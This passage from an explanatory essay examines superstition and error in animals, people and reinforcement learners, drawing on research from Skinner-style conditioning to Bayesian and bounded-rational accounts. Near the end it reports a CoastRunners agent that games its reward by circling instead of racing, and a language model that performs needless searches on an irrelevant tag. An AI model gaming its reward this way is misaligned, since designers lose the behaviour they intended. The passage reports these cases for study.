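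This mouse isn't superstitious in the sense used so far. As long as predators are more common when the grass rustles than when it is still, ΔP is above zero and running protects the mouse, even when a particular run is needless.

### Sounds that an animal can't tell apart

Foster and Kokko then extend their model to several cues, and here selection can favour responding to a cue that never signals anything. Suppose wind in the treetops makes a similar sound but never means a predator. A mouse that can't tell the two sounds apart has to treat them alike. If a fraction f of all rustles come from the grass, the chance of a predator behind any one rustle is 0.05f, and running pays when f is above 20%. In general, selection favours responding to a set of indistinguishable cues when

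(f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …) × b > c

where each f is a cue's share of the total and each p is its probability of a real link. A cue with p = 0 can be part of the set if the others make up for it.

If half the rustles come from the grass, the mouse loses 1 per rustle by running from all of them and an average of 2.5 by ignoring them. It should run, even though half the rustles come from the treetops, where no predator could hide. If only a tenth come from the grass, the mouse still loses 1 per rustle by running but only 0.5 on average by ignoring them. It should then ignore every rustle, including the dangerous ones, so the same limitation can also make a learner miss a real cause.

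The argument holds only if the mouse cannot tell the sounds apart. When half the rustles come from the grass, a mouse that could tell the difference would run only from the rustles in the grass and lose an average of 0.5 per rustle instead of 1. Selection should therefore favour sharper hearing, unless its drawbacks outweigh the 0.5 saved per rustle.

### What the learner already knows

In 2007 the biologists Jan Beck and Wolfgang Forstmeier compared a learning animal to a statistician who must decide how much evidence is enough to call a pattern real. An animal that accepts patterns too easily becomes superstitious, while one that demands too much evidence misses real causes. They argued that any animal that learns from coincidences will sometimes be superstitious, but prior knowledge can reduce both kinds of mistake.

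Suppose a man falls ill after eating a new kind of mushroom, and on another day his team wins while he is wearing a green scarf. Acting on either link loses him 1 point of reward and ignoring a real one loses him 20, so he should act if the link is more than 5% likely. Each coincidence is ten times as likely if the link is real as if it isn't. If he first thought the mushroom had a 2% chance of causing illness and the scarf a 0.1% chance of helping his team, Bayes' rule raises these to about 17% and 1%, so he should avoid the mushroom but not bother wearing the scarf. A child who doesn't yet know that a scarf is unlikely to affect a football match might start by giving both links a 2% chance, and would adopt both habits on the same evidence.

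Beck and Forstmeier made a verbal argument and did not test it quantitatively. Killeen, whose pigeons could often tell whether they had switched off a light, has a similar view of why animals make mistakes. According to the news article *Evolutionary reasons for believing in luck* (2011), he thinks prior beliefs or too little data could lead birds to false conclusions.

### When to stop testing a ritual

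A learner can also gather more evidence before deciding, but this has a drawback. Kevin Abbott and Tom Sherratt, of Carleton University in Canada, studied the trade-off in 2011. *Evolution of superstition* (2011), a blog post by a colleague, describes their problem as a slot machine with two levers. The player knows the left lever returns 30 cents for a 25-cent bet, but knows nothing about the right one. Abbott and Sherratt simulated players who started with some belief about the unknown lever and updated it by Bayes' rule. They defined superstition as choosing the less profitable lever.

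The same reasoning applies to a ritual. A fisherman touches a charm before every trip and has always come home with a catch. The ritual takes time and trouble, which he values at 1. He thinks there is a 20% chance that he would catch nothing if he skipped it, a loss he values at 100. He could settle the question by skipping the ritual on one trip.

With N trips left, keeping the ritual costs N. Testing it on the next trip costs 0.2 × (100 + N − 1) on average, because there is a 20% chance that he loses the catch and then resumes the ritual for the remaining trips. Testing is cheaper only if he has at least 25 trips left. The answer changes with the cost of the ritual and his initial belief:

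| Cost of the ritual per trip | Initial belief that it works | Trips left for a test to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25 or more |
| 0.1 | 20% | 250 or more |
| 1 | 2% | 3 or more |

Abbott and Sherratt also found that superstition is more likely when a ritual's drawbacks are small compared with its apparent benefit, and when the learner already leans towards believing in it. They found that a longer future can make superstition more or less likely, depending on the initial belief. The fisherman needs many trips ahead of him to justify a test. But someone who doubts the charm might try it only if he had a long time to benefit from it, and an early run of good luck could then persuade him to keep using it.

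The fisherman can follow the best possible plan and still be permanently wrong, like the learner that gave up on a good button after a few failures. With 20 trips left, he should keep touching the charm even if it does nothing.

### Does a needless act require a false belief?

The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle apply the same argument to human judgement. According to their error management theory, natural selection favours a bias towards the less harmful of two kinds of mistake. For example, people tend to judge an approaching sound to be closer than it is, which gives them extra time to get out of the way. Overrating one's control may likewise be useful when trying takes little effort and success brings a large benefit.

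But a learner can choose a needless act for its expected payoff without believing anything false. The mouse may run every time while correctly expecting a false alarm 19 times out of 20, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. A program that learns values would correctly estimate −1 for running and −5 for staying, so it would always choose to run. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson raised this objection in 2010. Error management theory adds little to the ordinary theory of maximising expected payoff unless it shows that selection favours distorted beliefs, and not only cautious actions.

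One reply is that an animal may be unable to judge how likely a danger is separately from how much harm it would do. If it runs only when a predator seems more likely than not, natural selection can make it run at a 5% risk only by raising its estimate of that risk above 50%. McKay and Efferson agree that the theory needs a limitation of this kind. It isn't clear how common such limitations are, though. Killeen's pigeons shifted towards whichever answer earned more food, so they could at least adjust their choices to the payoffs.

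Defenders of the theory can also cite false judgements that don't affect a person's reward, such as those of the people who overrated the useless headache drug. They misjudged the drug itself, and didn't just choose the wrong action, but this doesn't show that the error arose because one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. The way they combined the records could have produced it without any evolved preference for the less harmful mistake.

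Foster and Kokko's example of confused cues is a more direct answer. If half the rustles come from the grass, the mouse's estimate of a 2.5% risk is right on average but too high for rustles from the treetops, where the risk is zero.

An experimenter could separate caution from exaggeration by lowering the penalty for staying when a predator is there. Suppose the penalty drops from 100 to 10 and the program is given the new value. If it accurately estimates the chance of a predator at 5%, its expected loss is 0.5 for staying and 1 for running, so it should stay. If it estimates the chance at 50%, its expected loss for staying is 5, so it will keep running.

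### Earning well or judging well

A program that always flees gets no data on what happens when it stays, so if the predators leave, its estimate of −5 for staying becomes false and nothing corrects it.

People who want an outcome badly enough to act every time face the same difficulty. In 2007 Helena Matute and three colleagues described it as a trade-off between maximising reward and judging one's own influence without bias. Estimating ΔP requires some trials without the action, but if the action works, skipping it lowers the chance of success on those trials.

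Suppose an action raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%, so ΔP is 0.4. After 100 trials, the learner can expect the following results:

| Trials on which it acts | Average number of successes | Standard error of its estimate of ΔP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 0.09 |
| 90 | 76 | 0.16 |
| 95 | 78 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 80 | No estimate is possible |

Someone who acts every time gets the most successes but can't tell from these trials whether the action contributed to any of them.

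Simulations by Matute and her colleagues showed that acting very often is usually the best way to obtain a desired outcome but also creates an illusion of control. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of conditioning, shows how the illusion can arise. It predicts the outcome by adding a value for the action to a value for the setting, which is always present. After each trial, the prediction error changes the value of everything that was present.

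Suppose the outcome arrives 80% of the time whatever the learner does, both values start at zero, and α = 0.1. The correct value for the action is zero, but these are the average values it reaches:

| Share of trials with the action | Value after 100 trials | Value after 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the learner always acts, the action and the setting always occur together, so they share the credit equally. If it skips the action on even a few trials, it eventually learns that the setting alone predicts the outcome just as well.

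People's illusions of control don't seem to fade as this rule predicts. Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, in *Making the Uncontrollable Seem Controllable*, let people respond as often as they liked. Those who responded more judged that they had more control, and the bias persisted as training went on. Response rate was also a better predictor of people's judgements than the contingency they had experienced. So a shortage of trials without the action can't be the whole explanation.

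People who act often may also care more about the outcome or want to feel competent. *The illusion of control* describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations from the effect of acting often. Each active participant could give medicine to fictitious patients, 80% of whom would recover without it, while a yoked partner watched the same screen but made no decisions. If the illusion came from protecting one's self-esteem, the partners should not have developed it, because they had no actions to take pride in. In two experiments with yoked pairs, published by Ion Yarritu, Matute and Vadillo in 2014, people who acted more often developed stronger illusions, and so did the partners who watched them. The frequency of the supposed cause therefore matters even for people who only watch.

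Engineers can build the trade-off between reward and accuracy into a program's objective. In *Trading off Rewards and Errors in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues score an algorithm on both the reward it earns and the accuracy of its estimates for every option. For example, the designer of an educational game may want to learn how well each teaching method works without driving students away by trying bad ones too often.

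### A taboo on a harmless berry

People also follow useful rules without knowing why they work. Some Latin American groups add a handful of ash to the pot when they cook maize. As *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) explains, the ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal, but the cooks generally give tradition as their only reason. People who follow such a tradition have a hard time telling a rule that prevents disease from one that does nothing.

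In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the same researchers (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) then asked whether a pointless rule can help a group learn a useful one. They trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which played together in each 1,000-step episode. Berries of 24 colours grew on the map, and eating one earned 4 points. One colour was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate it, each berry earned that agent only 1 point.

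Each agent could fire a beam at another. When one did, the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour. Shooting an agent marked in this way gained the shooter a net 15 points, while the target still lost 35 and the mark was removed. In other populations, a harmless berry was taboo as well.

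Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. An agent that ate a berry every 10 steps would lose 150 points if the poison took effect with 500 steps left. But by then it would have eaten many other berries. The training program also updated the agents on stretches of only 100 steps, so a poisonous berry and its effect never fell within the same stretch. The 35-point penalty for breaking a taboo is much smaller, but it can come soon after the agent eats the berry, which makes credit assignment easier.

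Adding the taboo on a harmless berry made the agents learn to avoid the poisonous one faster. Köster and colleagues explain this by the order in which the agents acquired their skills:

1. Early in training, agents broke more taboos when two berries were forbidden, which gave the others more targets.
2. The others became better at punishing. This skill is the same for both taboos, since an agent has to spot the changed colour, get close and aim.
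3. Once punishment was reliable, agents learned which berries to avoid, including the poisonous one.

Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, even though their map contained twice as many forbidden berries. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared 15 populations of each kind. Populations with two taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though only the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Earnings were counted after subtracting the reward lost through punishment. The pointless rule therefore helped in the middle of training, but there is no good evidence that it improved the final result.

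The evidence that the extra taboo has an effect is stronger than the evidence that it works by giving agents practice at punishing. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more early on spent much less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). Among those with two, the correlation was weaker and could easily have been due to chance (r = −0.39, p = 0.15). Learning to avoid one colour might also have helped agents learn to avoid another. A useful control would mark agents at random, which would give the others practice at punishing without adding a second forbidden berry.

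Köster and colleagues also built the reward for punishing into the game and chose the taboos themselves. They say their results don't show that human societies evolved pointless rules because such rules help people learn to enforce important ones.

It was reasonable for an individual agent to avoid the harmless berry. Eating it earned 4 points but risked a penalty of 35, so it was a bad choice whenever the chance of punishment was above 4/35, or about 11%. Twenty-two other colours were safe and permitted, so an agent lost little by giving up this one. A low estimate of the reward for eating the berry was accurate, because eating it did lead to punishment. A belief that the berry was poisonous would have been false, but nothing in the experiment required the agents to hold it.

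Köster and colleagues also switched off learning and placed trained agents alone in a room with only one berry. Agents trained with two taboos still avoided the harmless taboo berry, although no other agent was there to punish them.

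## What counts as an error for a learner?

The agents that went on avoiding a harmless berry when no other agent was there to punish them lost reward by it, but they had drawn the right lesson from their training. Whether they were making an error depends on the standard. A learner can go wrong in at least five ways:

- It represents something falsely, for example with an estimate that differs from the true value.
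- It earns less reward than the best policy would.
- Its conclusions don't follow from its prior beliefs and its data.
- It uses a worse procedure than the best one its computing power allows.
- It fails to do what its designer built it for, or what natural selection favoured it for.

### One agent, five verdicts

Suppose an agent can press a lever for food, and now always spins round once before pressing. Food follows 80% of presses, with or without a spin. The agent has pressed 100 times after a spin and got food 80 times. Early on, it also pressed twice without spinning and, by bad luck, got nothing. If it initially considered every rate of food equally likely, Bayes' rule gives estimates of 81/102 (about 0.79) for pressing after a spin and 1/4 for pressing directly. The agent always takes the action with the higher estimate. Its designer wanted it to get food on at least 70% of presses.

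At first, spinning doesn't reduce the learner's reward. Later, each spin reduces it by 0.02, where food is worth 1. Finally, someone changes the lever so that it responds best to a quick press. Pressing after a spin now brings food only 40% of the time, while pressing directly still brings it 80% of the time.

| Is the agent making an error? | Free spin | Spin costs 0.02 | Changed lever |
|---|---|---|---|
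| False representation | Yes, 0.25 for direct pressing should be 0.8 | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, and 0.79 for pressing after a spin is now false too |
| Less reward than the best policy | No | Yes, by 0.02 per press | Yes, by 0.42 per press |
| Incorrect inference | No | No | No, if its prior rules out changes in the lever |
| Worse than the best procedure it could run | No | Depends what other boxes it has to handle | Depends what other boxes it has to handle |
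| Failure of its function | No | No | Yes, it gets food on only 40% of presses |

The agent with the changed lever loses more than half the reward it could earn, yet it draws the right conclusions from its prior and data. As it keeps spinning, its estimate for pressing after a spin falls towards 0.4 but stays well above 0.25, so it never presses directly again.

A learner whose prior allowed levers to change would give its two old failures less and less weight. Its estimate for pressing directly would drift back towards 0.5, and it would soon try a direct press and discover its mistake. Both learners follow Bayes' rule. The standard of correct inference takes the prior as given, so an agent can meet it even if it is convinced, because of its prior, that any change of behaviour leads to a trap.

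### Allowing for limited computing power

Correct inference and the best policy may both require more computation than a learner can do. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed a standard that allows for this. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived. No real computer can do this in chess. A program that searched to the end of the game for the best move would lose on time, because the search might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

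Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs. For a machine M and a set of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = the program l, among those M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

where V is the program's average utility across the environments, weighted by how likely each one is. A computer with a fixed memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must be the best. Some program can therefore always meet this standard.

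They also prove a result for tasks such as sorting mail, where each second of computing lowers the value of a decision by the same amount, c. If each procedure has an average quality q and takes t seconds, the best program always uses the procedure with the highest q − ct. Suppose one method of reading addresses has an average quality of 0.9 and takes three seconds per letter, while another has an average quality of 0.8 and takes one second. If c is 0.1, the methods are worth 0.6 and 0.7, so the machine should use the less accurate one. The extra letters it puts in the wrong bins don't count as errors by this standard.

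Limited computing power doesn't justify the spin if the agent only ever faces one box with the original lever, because a program that presses directly is simpler and earns 0.02 more. But suppose the agent faces a new box at every press, and one box in ten has a lever that works only after a spin. The agent could inspect each box first, which takes a second of computing and reduces its reward by 0.05.

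| Program | Average reward per press |
|---|---|
| Always spin | 0.780 |
| Never spin | 0.720 |
| Inspect the box, then decide | 0.748 |

Always spinning is best, although the spin is useless in nine boxes out of ten. On a computer five times as fast, inspecting would carry a penalty of 0.01 and earn 0.788, so always spinning would be an error. On the slower computer, always spinning would remain best as long as fewer than 8% of the boxes contained the changed lever.

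Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. They value a mental shortcut by the expected utility of its result, minus the expected loss of utility from the time and mental resources it uses. One version of their formula is based on the environment the person is really in, and another on the information available to the person, including whatever evolution supplied. Someone who keeps spinning just after the lever has changed could fail the first test and pass the second.

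People sometimes choose options in proportion to how often each is rewarded. If option A is rewarded in 70% of rounds and option B in the other 30%, matching these percentages earns an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 rewards per round, while always choosing A earns 0.7. Edward Vul and colleagues calculated how many mental simulations of the outcome a limited agent should run before each choice. A single simulation would produce exactly this matching. Three simulations and a majority vote would earn about 0.61, or 6% more, which isn't worthwhile if the extra simulations make each round more than 6% longer. But someone who has noticed that A is rewarded more often could choose it every time without simulating anything. Limited resources therefore explain the habit only if something prevents people from using that simpler rule.

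A researcher who can assume any limits on a learner could make almost any habit look optimal. The method Lieder and Griffiths recommend allows researchers to revise the assumed limits when a prediction fails, so it is important to measure those limits independently. People can still fall short of a bounded-optimal model. In simple perceptual decisions, for example, they gather more information than is optimal under the model.

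Lieder and Griffiths present their approach as a way to model the mind and deny that it is "a new standard of normativity" for human judgement. In a summary of his research, Lieder (2020) goes further and redefines human rationality as making the best use of the mind's limited resources. Under this definition, many false beliefs would count as rational, since a person can make the best use of limited resources and still be wrong.

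### Can a learner from reward represent anything falsely?

A stone on a slope can roll the wrong way for our purposes, but it doesn't misrepresent the slope. To say that a learner has a false belief, we need some account of what makes one of its internal states stand for something. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out an account by the philosopher Fred Dretske, using a bird that learns to eat red pellets:

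1. A state of the bird's visual system goes with the presence of red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns to do so partly because the state goes with red pellets.

According to Dretske, the state then has the function of indicating red pellets, and the bird in some sense believes one is present. If a red bead later puts the bird in the same state, the state still has that function but there is no pellet, so the bird misrepresents the bead as food.

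Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, argues that a signal's meaning depends on what must be true for the response to it to succeed. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so on her account the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms.

The spinning agent's estimate of 0.25 for direct pressing fits these accounts fairly well. The learning rule moves the estimate towards the reward that follows, and the agent relies on such estimates because they usually track reward. The estimate is correct if direct pressing brings food a quarter of the time, and false otherwise. A programmer connected the estimate to the choice of action, whereas learning made that connection in Dretske's bird. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett has objected that Dretske gives no clear reason why learning should count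 and design or evolution should not. If design counts too, a value estimate can be a false representation.

Unlike a value estimate, a policy on its own resembles an instruction, which can be harmful or pointless but not false. An agent trained by the reward-inaction rule stores only how likely it is to take each action, such as spinning, much as Michie's matchbox held only beads. The agents that walked to a corner in Invest had value estimates as well as policies. Those estimates could have been false, but nobody examined them.

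### Functions that come from history

Butlin argues that a thing's history can create standards for it. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping by earlier hearts helped animals survive, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. He argues that learning can create functions too, and that reinforcement learning can give a whole system goals if the learning process takes account of how the system's outputs change its later inputs and rewards. By this test DQN, the program that learned Atari games, is an agent, unlike an image classifier that learned from labelled pictures.

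This view has the odd consequence that a superstitious action cannot malfunction when it fails to produce reward. Butlin describes reinforcement learning as repeating only those actions whose effects contribute to greater reward. Accidental reward is an exception. The spin did nothing to produce the food that strengthened it, so producing food is not its function. If anything has failed, it is the learning process that preserved the spin, and even that process may work well most of the time.

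Two systems that move identically can also have different standards for error if they were trained differently. Suppose an engineer records the spinning agent and trains a second program to predict its moves from the recordings. Butlin argues that such an imitator is not an agent, even if it behaves identically, because its training did not depend on what its moves led to. Its function is to match the recordings, so each spin is a correct output for the imitator, even though the same spin is useless to the original agent.

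### What a general agent has to get right

Even a policy that stores no predictions may reveal a good deal about the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume the following:

- The environment has a finite number of situations, which the agent can fully observe. It can get from any situation to any other.
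- The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results never change.
- The agent accepts goals that consist of up to n steps in order, or a choice between such sequences.
- For each of these goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Anyone who has the agent's policy can then work out an estimate P̂ of the probability P that an action leads from one situation to another. The error is at most

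|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Richens and colleagues obtain the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals and seeing which option it pursues. In the lever example, one could ask the agent to get food either on more than 75 of its next 100 presses or on 75 or fewer, and to show its choice by its first move. If food follows 80% of presses, a capable agent will try for more than 75. As the threshold rises, the agent will switch to the lower option at about 80, and that switching point gives the estimate of the rate.

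With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for an 80% event is within about 0.06 of the true probability. An agent this capable could not act as if direct pressing brought food only 25% of the time. The spinning agent is not this capable, because it would choose wrongly whenever a goal required it to press without spinning. The theorem therefore does not rule out false beliefs in agents that are good at only a few tasks.

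It also allows false beliefs about rare events. For an event with a probability of 1%, the error can be as large as 0.015, so a very capable agent might ignore the event or expect it more than twice as often as it happens. Richens and colleagues separately prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results does not need to encode any of these probabilities.

In experiments with a simulated environment of 20 situations and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the last assumption. The probabilities recovered from their policies were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

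The theorem does not show that an agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. The method also recovers the real probabilities, which makes it less useful for finding false beliefs. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the agent's own picture of the world, right or wrong. This variant assumes that the agent has such a picture and acts almost optimally according to it, so it can't prove that a reward learner has beliefs.

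### Why no learner can avoid all error

In the eighteenth century the philosopher David Hume pointed out that past regularities don't guarantee future ones. We can't justify relying on them by saying they have held so far, because this assumes what we are trying to prove. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved related results about learning algorithms, known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

Suppose a box lights up in one of five colours, and for each colour its lever either always gives a reward or never does. A learner that has tried three colours faces four possibilities for the other two, since the lever may give a reward for both, for neither, for only the first, or for only the second. Whatever the learner predicts for these two colours, both predictions will be right in one case, exactly one will be right in two cases, and neither will be right in the remaining case. Averaged over the four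 cases, every learner gets half of these predictions right, however it generalises.

Some learning methods can still be better than others in practice. The average treats every possible world as equally likely, and most of those worlds have no pattern to find. With 20 colours there are about a million possible boxes, and a simple rule describes only a few of them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that researchers usually avoid such results by giving simpler hypotheses more weight. If the real world has simple patterns, learners that look for them will do better.

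The theorem also doesn't excuse errors about cases the learner has already observed. The person who saw complete records for the useless headache drug didn't have to guess what happened to untreated patients. A learner that sees the results of both buttons on every round also has the evidence it needs, so it makes an error if it gives more weight to results that confirm its choice. Hume's problem may excuse a wrong guess about an untried action, but not a failure to use the results of actions the learner has tried many times.

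### The dispute over human irrationality

Psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about which standard to apply to people. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. In one version of the problem, 85% of participants thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who bet on this judgment would pay more for a ticket that wins less often. Inattention and random noise are poor explanations, because the error has a consistent direction and graduate students trained in statistics made it too.

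The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments could not show people to be fundamentally irrational. In his view, we justify rules of reasoning by testing them against people's considered intuitions, much as linguists test rules of grammar against what native speakers find acceptable. If the rules come from human intuition, human competence in reasoning must be sound. When people give seemingly wrong answers, then, either they have slipped in applying that competence or the experimenter has chosen the wrong rule.

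Cohen is right that critics of human reasoning can rely only on human reasoning. But a person's intuitions can conflict. Someone may accept that a part can't be more probable than the whole and still judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is a mistake by their own rule.

It isn't always obvious which intuition to reject, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Paul Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected-utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

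Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, objects to how experimenters use the rules of probability. Some theories of probability apply only to repeated events, and in everyday speech "probable" can mean "plausible". When Klaus Fiedler asked how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, the error rate fell from about nine in ten to about two in ten. Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had already shown that asking for counts reduces the error. People often have to judge single cases, and their answers can be mistaken even if a different question would have prevented the mistake.

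Gigerenzer also argues that we should judge a way of thinking by how well it works in its environment. A simple rule that ignores some information may be biased, but its estimates may vary less from sample to sample than those of a more complicated method. Suppose the simple rule has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.01, while the complicated method has no bias but a variance of 0.04. The simple rule has the lower average squared error, 0.02 compared with 0.04. With ten times as much data, the variances might fall to 0.001 and 0.004, and the complicated method would have the lower error. So a biased rule can be the better choice for a learner with little experience.

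In 2000 Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied errors by comparing people with one another. People who made errors on one problem tended to make them on others, so the errors were not all random slips. On many problems, people with higher scores on ability tests made fewer errors, which suggests that limited mental capacity causes some errors. On problems where higher scorers came no closer to the official answer, Stanovich and West seriously considered that the official answer might be wrong. A critic could reply that people who do well on such tests have often had the same education as the experimenters, so their agreement is weak evidence that the official answer is right.

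The two sides disagree partly because they use different standards. Tversky and Kahneman compare people's answers with the rules of probability, while Gigerenzer judges people's methods by their results in real environments. The same person can do badly by one standard and well by the other. But the two sides also disagree about facts, such as how people understood the question, and experiments can help settle those disagreements. A defender might say that people who overrated the headache drug were reporting how many treated patients recovered. However, participants in the experiment with a light and electric shocks estimated nearly equal shock rates with the light on and off, but still tended to say that the light caused shocks.

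### Is the agent mistaken, or does it want something else?

To say that the spinning agent loses reward, an observer has to know what it is after. If it likes spinning, it may be getting exactly what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe any agent by a goal, in the form of a reward for each action in each situation, and a planner, which is the method that turns the goal into behaviour. All the agent's reasoning and all its biases belong to the planner. The spinning agent's behaviour then has at least four explanations:

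| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| To get food | Sensible, except that it underrates direct pressing |
| To do exactly what the agent does, including the spin | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing exactly that | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| None | Produces the same behaviour whatever the goal |

Any goal is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always imagine a planner that ignores the goal and produces that behaviour. This is true even if the observer already knows the agent's behaviour in every situation, so watching the agent more wouldn't help.

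A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Take the shortest description of any goal and planner that fit the behaviour.
2. Run the planner on the goal, which gives the agent's policy.
3. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the last three explanations in the table.
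4. Each of those is therefore almost as short as the shortest possible explanation.

Reversing both the goal and the planning in an explanation of an agent's behavior also takes very little code. An agent that wants food and plans sensibly is about as simple as one that hates food and always does the opposite of what would serve its goal. Yet someone trying to help the agent would need to know which description was true.

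Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations are longer than the strange ones, because a sensible explanation has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. They call this a conjecture, and their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. An explanation that is "almost as short" may still be much less probable. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. The size and even the direction of these differences in length depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives good reason to doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will lead to the sensible one, but it doesn't prove that this will always lead to a strange one.

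People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone. We make such an assumption when we say that Skinner's hungry pigeons wanted food, which is reasonable but can't be proved from a record of their movements.

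### How far does access to the code help?

If the learner is a program, researchers can inspect its code. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confident manner that he has an even stronger hand. Both explanations fit her call. But if Alice were a program, one version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above one half, while the other would calculate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below one half. Reading the code would show which version she was, as long as the variables meant what their names suggested.

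The spinning agent's code adjusts each estimate according to the rewards that follow the action, so the number works as a prediction of reward whatever the programmer called it. The code also sets the reward at 1 for food and either 0 or −0.02 for a spin. Researchers can therefore say that the agent's estimate for direct pressing is false, and that its reward gives it no reason to spin. They still have to assume that a number the program corrects in this way is a prediction, but that is a much weaker assumption than those we make about people.

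Reading the code helps less when the agent has only a policy. Researchers can calculate how much reward the spin loses, but they won't find an estimate of reward that explains it. They may not be able to tell whether the agent expects the spin to bring food or now pursues spinning for its own sake, and the question may have no answer.

A large neural network raises a further difficulty, because training sets its internal numbers and nobody has labelled them. The language model that searched the web whenever a question carried an irrelevant tag earned nothing for its needless searches. Researchers can see that from the reward, but they can't tell from it whether the model represented searching as useful or had simply acquired a habit. They would have to work out what its internal activity stands for, which is the same problem as checking what Alice's variables mean.

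Even someone who has read all of the code may not know what the designer wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that got a high score by crashing round in circles and never finished the course. The agent did well by the reward in its code, and we can say it failed only if we know that its designers wanted it to race.
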